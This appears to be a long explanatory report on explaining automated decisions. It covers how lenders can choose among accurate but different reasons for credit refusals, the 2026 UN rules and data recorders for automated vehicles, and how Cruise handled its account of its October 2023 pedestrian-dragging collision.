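Auditors can look for such changes by comparing a firm's answers with a second source of data. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) reports that, in tests on census data, this method caught randomly changed answers 80% of the time and shifted scores 57% of the time. For a lender, the obvious second source is its record of loans granted and refused, which is harder to rewrite for an audit because applicants have their own copies of the decision letters.

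## Choosing the most convenient of several valid explanations

A lender can mislead an applicant without rigging its model or telling her anything false, because a refusal usually has several accurate explanations and the lender chooses which one she receives.

### One refusal, three leading reasons

Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 40:

$$\text{score} = \text{income (thousands)} - \text{card utilisation (\%)} + 4 \times \text{account age (years)}$$

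An applicant earns 45,000, uses 50% of her card limit and has had an account for three years, so she scores 45 − 50 + 12 = 7. To find the main reason for the refusal, the lender compares her with other people and counts the points she loses on each input. The first two comparisons below come from the CFPB's official commentary, and the third is the alternative FinRegLab describes.

| Compared with | Points lost on income | Points lost on utilisation | Points lost on account age | Leading reason |
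|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (70, 30%, 8 years) | 25 | 20 | 20 | Income |
| Applicants just above the passing mark (50, 25%, 4 years) | 5 | 25 | 4 | Utilisation |
| Highest possible score (say 100, 0%, 20 years) | 55 | 50 | 68 | Account age |

All these figures are correct, but they would lead her to do different things. She could pass by paying her cards down to 17% of the limit, perhaps within a few months. If the letter puts income first, she may give up, because she would need to earn 78,000 to pass on income alone.

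The lender may have its own reasons to prefer one explanation. Suppose it had recently cut her card limit from 10,000 to 3,000 while she owed 1,500. The cut raised her utilisation from 15% to 50%, and without it she would have scored 42 and passed. The lender would probably prefer to cite her income rather than a rise in utilisation that it caused.

The lender couldn't hide utilisation completely here, because a letter has room for all three reasons. But in a model with hundreds of inputs, a reason that ranks first in one comparison may rank sixth in another and be left out of the letter. The commentary forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, but the comparison determines which reasons count as principal. The commentary also allows other methods if they produce "substantially similar" results, which is a loose standard when the two methods it describes can differ this much from each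 other.

Shapley values don't remove the choice. For a weighted sum like this one, as Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, shows, they reduce to

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of input $j$, $x_j$ is the applicant's value and $\bar{x}_j$ is the average in the reference group. For account age and the average of all applicants, that gives 4 × (3 − 8) = −20, the same as in the table.

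If the applicant has the same value as everyone in the reference group, the bracket is zero and the input gets no share, however large its weight. A bank whose model penalises women could therefore keep a refused woman's sex out of the reasons by comparing her only with other women. Bordt and colleagues showed a similar effect on artificial data with two groups of people. When they explained one person's result against everybody instead of against her own group, almost the entire attribution moved from one input to another.

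### Why explanation methods disagree

A firm can also choose among attribution methods, which measure different things and can disagree even about the lender's simple formula. The gradient, which underlies many saliency maps, is the change in the score when an input rises by one unit. It is 1 for income, −1 for utilisation and 4 for account age, so account age ranks first. If the lender recorded account age in months, its gradient would be 1/3 and it would rank last. Another method, Gradient×Input, multiplies each gradient by the applicant's value for that input. This gives 45, −50 and 12, so utilisation ranks first. Shapley values, calculated against the average applicant, rank income first.

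LIME and SHAP differ further on a complex model because they approximate it in different ways. They also use different units. In the set-up of *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), SHAP values are shares of a probability, while LIME's coefficients give the effect of a typical-sized change in an input. The sizes of the two sets of numbers can therefore be compared only after rescaling, and researchers often compare rankings instead.

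Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often this matters. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between the explanations. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

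The researchers turned the interviewees' complaints into six measures. Four of them compare the top inputs in two explanations. Suppose one explanation of a refusal lists utilisation, missed payments, income and account age, all counting against the applicant. The other lists utilisation, account age, income and number of cards, but counts income in her favour.

| Measure | Share of the top inputs that | Value in this example |
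|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | appear in both lists | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | appear in both lists at the same position | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | appear in both lists with the same direction | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | match in both position and direction | 0.25 |

The other two measures compare how both explanations order any chosen set of inputs. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of input pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

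Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to models trained on data about criminal defendants (COMPAS), loan applicants (German Credit), news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for at least several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, than on COMPAS, which has seven. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

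Some methods agreed consistently. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradient×Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a starting point to the actual input. This may be because the methods in each pair are mathematically similar. In a weighted sum like the lender's formula, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the first pair must give identical results, and so must the second if the path starts from zero. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weak evidence that either gives the right reason.

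LIME and SHAP agreed much better on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when they scored whole regions of the picture. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Methods may agree more when they rank fewer, larger units, which would also be a reason to group a credit model's inputs before ranking them.

Recent studies of credit data found more agreement, at least about which inputs matter. In *XALIGN* (2026), two versions of SHAP and LIME agreed that having less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings raised an applicant's predicted risk in the German Credit data. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs across a set of loans. But the order differed, and LIME's top input, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Home ownership might therefore come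 first in a letter from a lender that used LIME and be missing from one sent by a lender that used SHAP.

### How people choose when explanations conflict

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP's about two-thirds of the time when it was shown, but Gradient×Input's only 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had been published, and almost another third were that the explanation matched their intuition.

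Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring a property such as fidelity.

Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky because one that looks sensible can conceal a flawed model. It also makes manipulation hard to distinguish from habit. A bank's data scientist may in good faith prefer an explanation that mentions income to one that mentions a postcode, but the applicant will be as badly informed as if the bank had meant to mislead her.

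The bank also chooses the model. Thackshanaramana B compared the SHAP explanations of models that made the same predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets. The rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. Explanations agreed much more between models of the same type, such as two built from decision trees, than between a tree model and a linear one. One cause is that a tree model can give extra weight to a combination, such as high debt together with missed payments, while a linear model has to spread that effect over separate inputs.

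Explanations with this kind of disagreement can both be right, because two models can reach the same decision in different ways. If the bank uses the tree model, the applicant should get the tree model's reasons. But a bank that has two equally accurate models could deploy the one whose reasons it is more comfortable giving, and every letter it sent would still accurately describe how that model decided.

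### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations leave even more room for choice. The applicant with a score of 7 could pass with an income of 78,000, utilisation of 17%, an account more than eleven years old, or many combinations of smaller changes. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person in the German Credit data with an ordinary complex model. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice accepted counterfactuals without specifying which one a company must report.

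We can't say that a firm has picked an explanation unfairly without a standard for the right pick. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) starts from all the counterfactuals the firm's procedure could have produced for a person, using any of the models and explanation methods it considered.

The firm also needs a rule for ranking the candidate explanations, such as preferring the one with the fewest changes, and a way to break ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked candidate under that rule.

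In one example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. She would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man, or if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been 31. Under a rule to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the firm should report the first, which changes two things instead of three and reveals that her sex mattered.

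The firm can avoid this by changing the rule after looking at the candidates. Suppose it says it reports the closest counterfactual, counting a change of sex or job type as 1 and scaling income and age to the range among the candidates. The distance is then $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.3^2} = 1.044$ to the male applicant and $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 1.025$ to the woman with a permanent job, so the second counterfactual is now the correct one to report. Both rules are standard. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of selective disclosure omittance.

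### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested detection on census income data, in a setup where a firm never reported counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. They used DiCE, a common program that swaps a person's details for those of other people until the decision changes. The swaps are random, so the results depend on a starting number called a seed.

The auditor first received the code, the model, the seeds and the firm's stated rule. For each person, the firm had generated ten counterfactuals with different seeds. When the firm claimed to report the closest one, the auditor could see that some of those reported were not the closest. When it claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no violations in the first ten cases, because the candidates often tied, but found eight in 100 cases.

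Detection became much harder when the auditor didn't know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues made 100 pairs of runs, varying the seed of either the model or DiCE. One run in each pair could change any detail, and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes per person, averaged over 500 people. So a firm that hid the role of sex could look better on a standard quality measure than one that hid nothing. Switching between versions of DiCE had a larger effect than changing the seed within one version.

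An auditor who sees only the explanations usually has nothing to compare them with. Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is then impossible unless something limits which models, methods and ranking rules the firm could have used. They describe one exception, in which a firm says that its model is a simple weighted sum, but its letters tell men that they needed to earn more than €50,000 and women that they needed to earn less than that. No weighted sum can behave this way, so applicants who pooled their letters could show that the firm's account was false.

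These experiments looked for cherry-picking in measures of quality, such as the number of changes. An auditor who could run the program might do better by counting how often sex appears among the changes, because it never does in the restricted runs. But a firm that offers advice has good reason to exclude changes of sex, since telling a woman that she would have got the loan as a man doesn't help her get the next one. The exclusion also withholds the counterfactual she would need if she suspected discrimination.

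### The case against explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues argue that better software could not fix these faults. An explanation helps people contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true, and a complex model has no single true reason for its decision. People can inspect the same code and data and still defend different attributions. A firm can therefore choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference group, and nobody can prove the resulting explanation wrong.

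People face similar problems when they ask each other for reasons, but they usually have some protection. A colleague who often gives false reasons loses their trust. An applicant refused by a bank may deal with it only once and can't test what it tells her, so the bank has less to lose by misleading her.

An independent examiner doesn't solve the problem, in their view. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, she must be able to submit cases and see the decisions. But then she no longer needs the explanation, because she can test directly whether the model treats men and women differently. If she also gets the source code, she can rule out crude manipulation, but she still can't show that a reasonable setting was the wrong one.

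The argument is strongest for discrimination, where the bank has the most to hide and an examiner can test decisions without its help. It is weaker for an applicant looking for a mistake in her file. She can't query the model, and testing how it treats thousands of people won't reveal that it counted somebody else's bankruptcy against her. A letter that names the bankruptcy will show her the mistake, even if another explanation method would have ranked the bankruptcy third instead of first.

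Bordt and colleagues concede that their alternative is unfinished. They don't know how much of what matters legally an examiner could establish just by submitting cases, and a full review would take considerable staff and money. They also aren't aware of any research on whether readable models work better when the two sides have opposed interests. The lender's formula at the start of this section is fully readable and still allowed three leading reasons, though an applicant who had the formula could work out all three herself.

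### Fixing the method in advance

One reply is to follow the practice FinRegLab recommends, in which a lender chooses its attribution method, reference group and reason codes while developing the model, then tests them on sample applicants before sending any notices. FinRegLab accepts that even good tools vary somewhat, but says thorough testing can show that the chosen tool gives accurate results. On this view, the lender's reasons have to be accurate enough for a notice, but they don't have to be the one true explanation of its model.

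FinRegLab's substitution test, which copies a good applicant's values into a refused applicant's file, answers part of the objection. If a lender blamed the refusal on the applicant's postcode, which the formula doesn't use, substituting another postcode would leave her score at 7 and show that the reason was false.

But the test doesn't settle which of several true reasons to give. Suppose the good applicant earns 90,000, uses 10% of her card limit and has a twelve-year-old account. Copying her income adds 45 points, her utilisation 40 and her account age 36, so all three reasons pass and income ranks first. With another good applicant, who earns 75,000, uses 5% of the limit and has a sixteen-year-old account, the gains are 30, 45 and 52, and account age ranks first. Averaging over many good applicants gives a steadier result, but it makes them the reference group. Lenders that already compare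 people with the best applicants then do better on the test than lenders that compare them with the passing mark.

Fixing the method in advance matters more than the test here, because it stops a lender from picking a different comparison for each applicant. The lender that reduced the customer's card limit would have to use the same comparison for her as for everyone else. It could still try several comparisons on thousands of past refusals and adopt the one whose explanations least often include something awkward. An auditor could then reproduce every letter without learning about the comparisons the lender rejected.

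To prevent that, someone other than the lender would have to make the choice. Hinns and colleagues recommend that fields such as banking adopt shared standards for the methods, the ranking rules and the changes a counterfactual may propose, and that firms declare their seeds beforehand. For US notices, a regulator could start by requiring one reference group. Applicants just above the passing mark would suit people who want to know what would have got them approved. In the example, comparing the applicant with this group identifies the debt that the applicant could pay off.

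Lenders would lose some flexibility. FinRegLab notes that comparing applicants against the highest possible score has the practical advantage that the lender doesn't have to adjust the comparison whenever it changes the passing score. Under the present rules, an examiner could still ask a lender to explain a sample of its refusals using both comparisons in the commentary. If the main reason often changed, the examiner could ask when the lender had chosen its comparison and what else it had tried.

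## Automated vehicles under the 2026 United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Manufacturers must convince the authorities that the automated driving system (ADS) is safe, report what goes wrong on the road, and fit a recorder that investigators can read. They do not have to give passengers a list of reasons when a car brakes for no apparent reason, as a US lender must when it refuses an applicant.

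### Who the rules bind, and from when

WP.29 adopted two parallel texts because countries regulate vehicles in one of two ways. In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates defects afterwards.

UN Regulation No. 185 sets rules for approving automated vehicles before sale. It falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of UN vehicle documents.

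The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the agreement's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or opted out.

The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The GTR doesn't bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. Members are expected to start that process or tell WP.29 in writing why they can't, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own regulations,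 but expects it to influence what US regulators regard as credible evidence of safety. China's national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

### Arguing that the car is safe

Under both texts, the manufacturer must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Neither text includes an equivalent of a driving test with a pass mark. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules depend less on strict test methods than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in use.

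In its safety case, the manufacturer might claim that the car rarely brakes hard without cause, citing 100,000 km of test drives with one needless stop. It then has to argue that the test routes resemble the roads where customers will use the car. If none of those routes had a life-size poster of a pedestrian beside the road, an assessor could find that gap without knowing how the software recognises people.

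The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a set of company procedures that covers the ADS from development until the last car leaves service. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. The manufacturer must test the ADS in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and show that the simulator is accurate enough to rely on. An authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests if it doubts the results.

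The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported adopting the GTR but objected to these rules, complaining that the January draft set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation and even covered the qualifications of individual staff who work on simulators. It also objected that nobody can yet measure a competent and careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters of the accompanying guidance have since proposed that manufacturers should explain how they define and apply that standard, and that no single approach should count as better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore use the same standard to defend quite different levels of safety.

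Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants each safety case to be independently evaluated, because otherwise it could become a manufacturer's unreviewed statement about its own product. The Alliance replies that outside review doesn't remove the subjectivity. That is true, but an outsider reviewing the safety case has less reason than the manufacturer to overlook gaps in it. The disagreement matters most in countries with self-certification, since elsewhere an approval authority reviews the safety case. That review may still be uneven. In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no matching assessment instructions, and some instructions with no matching requirement.

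Engineers already have voluntary standards for this work. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address and calls for independent assessment. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and builds on two older standards, ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for functions that prove inadequate even though nothing has broken. The poster is the kind of problem ISO 21448 addresses, because the camera, computer and brakes would all be working as designed.

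### Reporting what happens on the road

Once the cars are in use, manufacturers must monitor them and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting in the draft GTR: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends.

The Alliance considers the thresholds too low. One depends on whether anyone needed medical attention, which the Alliance says could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Another depends on whether the vehicle had to be towed, and slight damage to a sensor may immobilise an automated car. The Alliance prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's existing crash-reporting order.

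Low reporting thresholds produce many trivial reports, but authorities may need those to notice a pattern. The European Commission has been testing measures that would reveal danger before a crash. Using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, it scored how well each measure distinguished crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time left before a collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority with such figures could see that one model of car kept forcing the drivers behind it to brake, even if nobody had been hurt.

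### What the recorder keeps

Each vehicle must carry a DSSAD, which records safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* divides this data into two groups. The first is a timestamped log of events, such as when someone switched the ADS on or off, when the car left the conditions the ADS was designed for, and when it fell back to a safe stop. The second is a continuous series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor data.

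Camera images belong to the second group. In spring 2026 the drafters made them mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, a correction listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026), the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had also put forward a proposal in February on "detected objects", meaning whatever the software registered as being around the car.

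Investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface that follows a public standard, whether the manufacturer stores them in the car or elsewhere. The manufacturer must also supply the information needed to interpret them. In a car that a person can also drive, the display must show when the ADS was switched on and off. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that data protection rules may limit who sees the exact times.

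The recorder also needs protection against unauthorised access and manipulation. Technical standard 1616.1 for these recorders provides for a lock on the car's diagnostic port, according to the standards retailer GlobalSpec. The lock keeps out an owner who wants to erase evidence, but it does not stop a manufacturer from interpreting the data selectively. An investigator can check the manufacturer's interpretation against the images and the damage to the vehicles.

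The required storage period is less clear. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, listed storage "for a defined period" among the emerging UN requirements. Under the older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, access to the data depends on national law. According to a note to that regulation, several countries require 2,500 time-stamped entries, or about six months of use.

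*Shaping the standard*, a statement from CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, welcomed the UN rules but warned that storing excessive or non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. Storing fourteen seconds of images for each collision should not cost much, though the objection would be stronger if cars had to keep images of every hard stop.

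### One needless stop

Suppose a car with an ADS is travelling at 50 km/h with a clear road ahead. It passes a bus shelter with a life-size poster of a pedestrian and brakes hard, and two seconds later the van behind runs into it. The collision triggers the recorder. Since the images start seven seconds before the impact, an investigator can see the five seconds before the car braked, as it travelled about 70 metres.

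| The investigator's question | What she can learn from the record |
|---|---|
| Was the ADS driving? | Yes, because the log shows that it was on and that nobody switched it off |
| When and how hard did the car brake? | Both, from the motion data |
| Was anybody in the road? | No, because the images show an empty road and a poster |
| Did the software register a pedestrian? | Only if the recorder kept the detected objects |
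| Why did it mistake the poster for a person? | Nothing |
| Would it brake there again? | Nothing, unless she can run tests with the same software |

The answer to the fourth question determines whom she turns to next. If the software registered a pedestrian, the fault is in recognition, but if it registered nothing, the engineers should look at how the car plans its movements or at the brakes. Without a record of the detected objects, she might blame the poster because it is the only apparent cause in the images.

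An investigator could test whether the poster caused the stop by replaying the recorded scene through the software, once unchanged and once with the poster removed. If the software brakes only in the first run, that is good evidence that the poster caused the stop, though it doesn't show which feature of the poster mattered. The test requires the same version of the software, and the recorded images may be only part of what the car used. If the car also relied on radar, or on something it had detected ten seconds earlier, the replay could come out differently.

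If the van had kept a longer distance, there would have been no collision, and the recorder would have kept the images only if something else about the stop counted as a trigger. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to find the fault through its own monitoring. A hundred harmless stops beside posters would be better evidence of the cause than one crash, but an investigator may never see them.

### Whether anyone must give the system's reasons

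The duties that Sidley and NHTSA describe concern what an ADS sensed, what state it was in, what it did, and why the manufacturer believes it is safe in general, but none of them requires the ADS to give the reason for a manoeuvre.

The closest thing to a duty to give reasons is a proposed amendment on handing control back to a person. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council suggested that when an ADS abandons a handover, it should promptly tell the user that it has done so and why, for example because the user was still looking at a phone. A system can report such a reason accurately because its programmers wrote the rule for abandoning the handover, whereas nobody wrote down why a neural network detected a person in a poster.

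This difficulty grows with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing how to steer and brake. In a system with separate components, one component identifies objects and passes a list of them to the next, so a recorder can copy the list. An end-to-end model may never produce such a list, in which case the fourth question in the table would have no answer even with a perfect recorder.

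Japan raised the problem with the drafting group in October 2026. Its paper says end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and are cheaper to deploy because they need fewer detailed maps. But it warns that people can see little of how these systems decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes identifying the issues, then discussing whether these systems need their own requirements, before amending the rules. A successor to the drafting group will take up this work. It first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver proposals.

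The guidance document will probably not settle the matter sooner. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists simulation, safety cases and monitoring among its subjects, but not AI. The UN rules are meant to be technology-neutral, so a manufacturer has the same duties whether its car follows handwritten rules or a neural network.

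WP.29's separate, non-binding 2024 considerations on AI recommend that a software update to an AI function should not significantly change anything an authority has certified unless certification resumes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities check how a manufacturer manages its data, training and changes, which would avoid special tests for AI products and make new approvals for model updates less frequent. Manufacturers could then repair the poster fault quickly. But authorities would have to rely on manufacturers' procedures to detect new faults introduced by retraining, because an argument based on the old model's tests may not hold for the new one.

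The ITU (2021), the UN agency for telecommunications, surveyed the public about what a self-driving car should do and record in a scenario it calls the Molly problem. An empty self-driving car hits a girl, Molly, who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Her parents would want to know whether the car detected her, when it detected her, and what it did next. A recorder can help answer all three questions if it keeps the detected objects, but much less if it keeps only images and speed. Some newer driving models can also explain their actions in words, but an investigator would need to check those explanations too.

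### European, British and American rules

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, covered vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking in designated car parks. It defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. This is easier to measure than a comparison with a careful driver because accident statistics exist for ordinary buses and taxis.

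A manufacturer applying under the 2022 text had to describe the structure of its software and how it determined the system's logic. It also had to give a "general explanation" of the design features that keep the car safe after a fault. Because these explanations concern the design, an authority could learn from them how the car is supposed to react to a broken camera, but not why it stopped at the bus shelter. The regulation does help with the replay test by providing for an identification number for the approved software.

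The EU's AI Act adds little to this, because most of its duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to cars, which are regulated under vehicle law. The Commission must still take the Act's main technical requirements into account, including those on record-keeping and transparency, when it writes new approval rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The van driver could not rely on Article 86 either, because it covers stand-alone uses such as credit scoring.

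Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more weight on openness. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving car drives, and it commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds what they need. The penalty is higher if the deception is linked to a death or serious injury. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame, which should make engineers more willing to discuss faults. Much of the system still needs detailed rules, and in June 2026 the government was consulting on the safety principles that authorised cars must meet (UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* (2026)).

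The United States has no federal approval for automated driving. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order, and in 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious ones to five days. In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to collect shorter reports for three more years. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and data recording, and will accept comments until 31 July 2027.

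Consumer Reports wants the crash reports to include more context, such as whether the car had left the conditions it was designed for, whether a system had failed, and whether a remote worker was assisting it. It also asks for the distance driven with the ADS on, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

California went further than federal law by requiring companies testing automated cars to report each year every occasion when the software or the test driver ended automated driving, with the cause of each. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, used categories such as "perception discrepancy". People at the company chose that label after the event, so it was a post-hoc explanation, and it was too brief to distinguish the poster from a missed cyclist.

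All these reports depend on what the company decides to tell the authority. The British offence is aimed at deception like that of the robotaxi company Cruise, which gave US regulators an incomplete account of what its car had done after a collision in San Francisco in October 2023.

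## The Cruise collision of October 2023 and the account given to regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. The car's cameras recorded everything. The car belonged to Cruise, in which General Motors (GM) held about 79%. Cruise briefed several authorities the next day, but its staff did not bring up the dragging themselves in any of those briefings.

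Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

### What happened on Fifth Street

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when a traffic light turned green. A woman was walking across the road ahead against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and landed in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

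Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the Cruise car's data:

| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, at the last moment when braking could have prevented contact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 30 km/h |
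| +1.78 | It stops, for less than a tenth of a second |
| +1.83 | It moves forward again, reaching about 12 km/h |
| +5.8 | The software detects an apparent wheel problem and orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian either. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked what it was before driving on.

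### What the software misjudged

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit, which part of the car was hit and how hard. It inferred the point of impact from the object's tracked position just before the collision. The pedestrian was mostly hidden from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, and they detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, classed the collision as a side impact, and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

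Even then, the car did not need to move. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but its digital map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

The software had also stopped recognising her as a pedestrian about 0.3 seconds before the impact. According to Exponent, this didn't contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. The error that mattered was in its estimate of her position. An investigator with only a log of the labels might have blamed the wrong part of the system.

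The car finally stopped because the software treated a difference in speed between one rear wheel and the others as a malfunction, not because it had detected a person underneath. Had the software not done so, the car could have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet.

Exponent established all this by replaying, frame by frame, what the software had detected, predicted and planned. Images and speeds alone would have shown the car moving off, but not that the software had registered a side impact. Exponent found no sign of a sensor or computer failure, though it relied on data that Cruise supplied and could not guarantee that they were complete. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and prepared an update that would have kept the car stationary.

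### What Cruise knew by the next morning

Within minutes of the collision, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but ended before the dragging. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. More than 200 employees took part in an online "war room", where staff soon concentrated on correcting those reports.

Evidence of the dragging arrived during the night. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. At 3:45 am, the director of systems integrity wrote in the war room that the car had driven forward "another 1-2 car lengths", as quoted in Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath, and he replied, "I believe so". More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed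 it again at 6:45.

The full 45-second video from nine cameras had been ready since 2:14 am. Nobody at Cruise knew, because the system sent no notification until it had uploaded the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later.

Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", which they believed at the time. After the 6:45 meeting, senior members of the team knew it was false, but staff kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at about the moment of impact. The head of communications later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

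### What each authority saw and heard

Cruise planned to play the full video for the authorities and wait for questions. Staff said the video would be clear without commentary. But the director of systems integrity was presenting from home over a poor internet connection, and according to Cruise's staff, the video froze or went blank in three of the four meetings.

| Authority | What Cruise showed or said on 3 October | When it received a copy of the full video |
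|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, with interruptions | It made no further request |
| NHTSA | Part of the full video | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Disputed | 13 October (DMV) |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
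| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without interruptions | They watched it several times in the meeting |

Before its meeting with Cruise, NHTSA emailed the company to ask how the car moved "following impact" and whether the system could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. A senior Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes from the company's preparatory meeting, and the team had an answer ready in case it came up.

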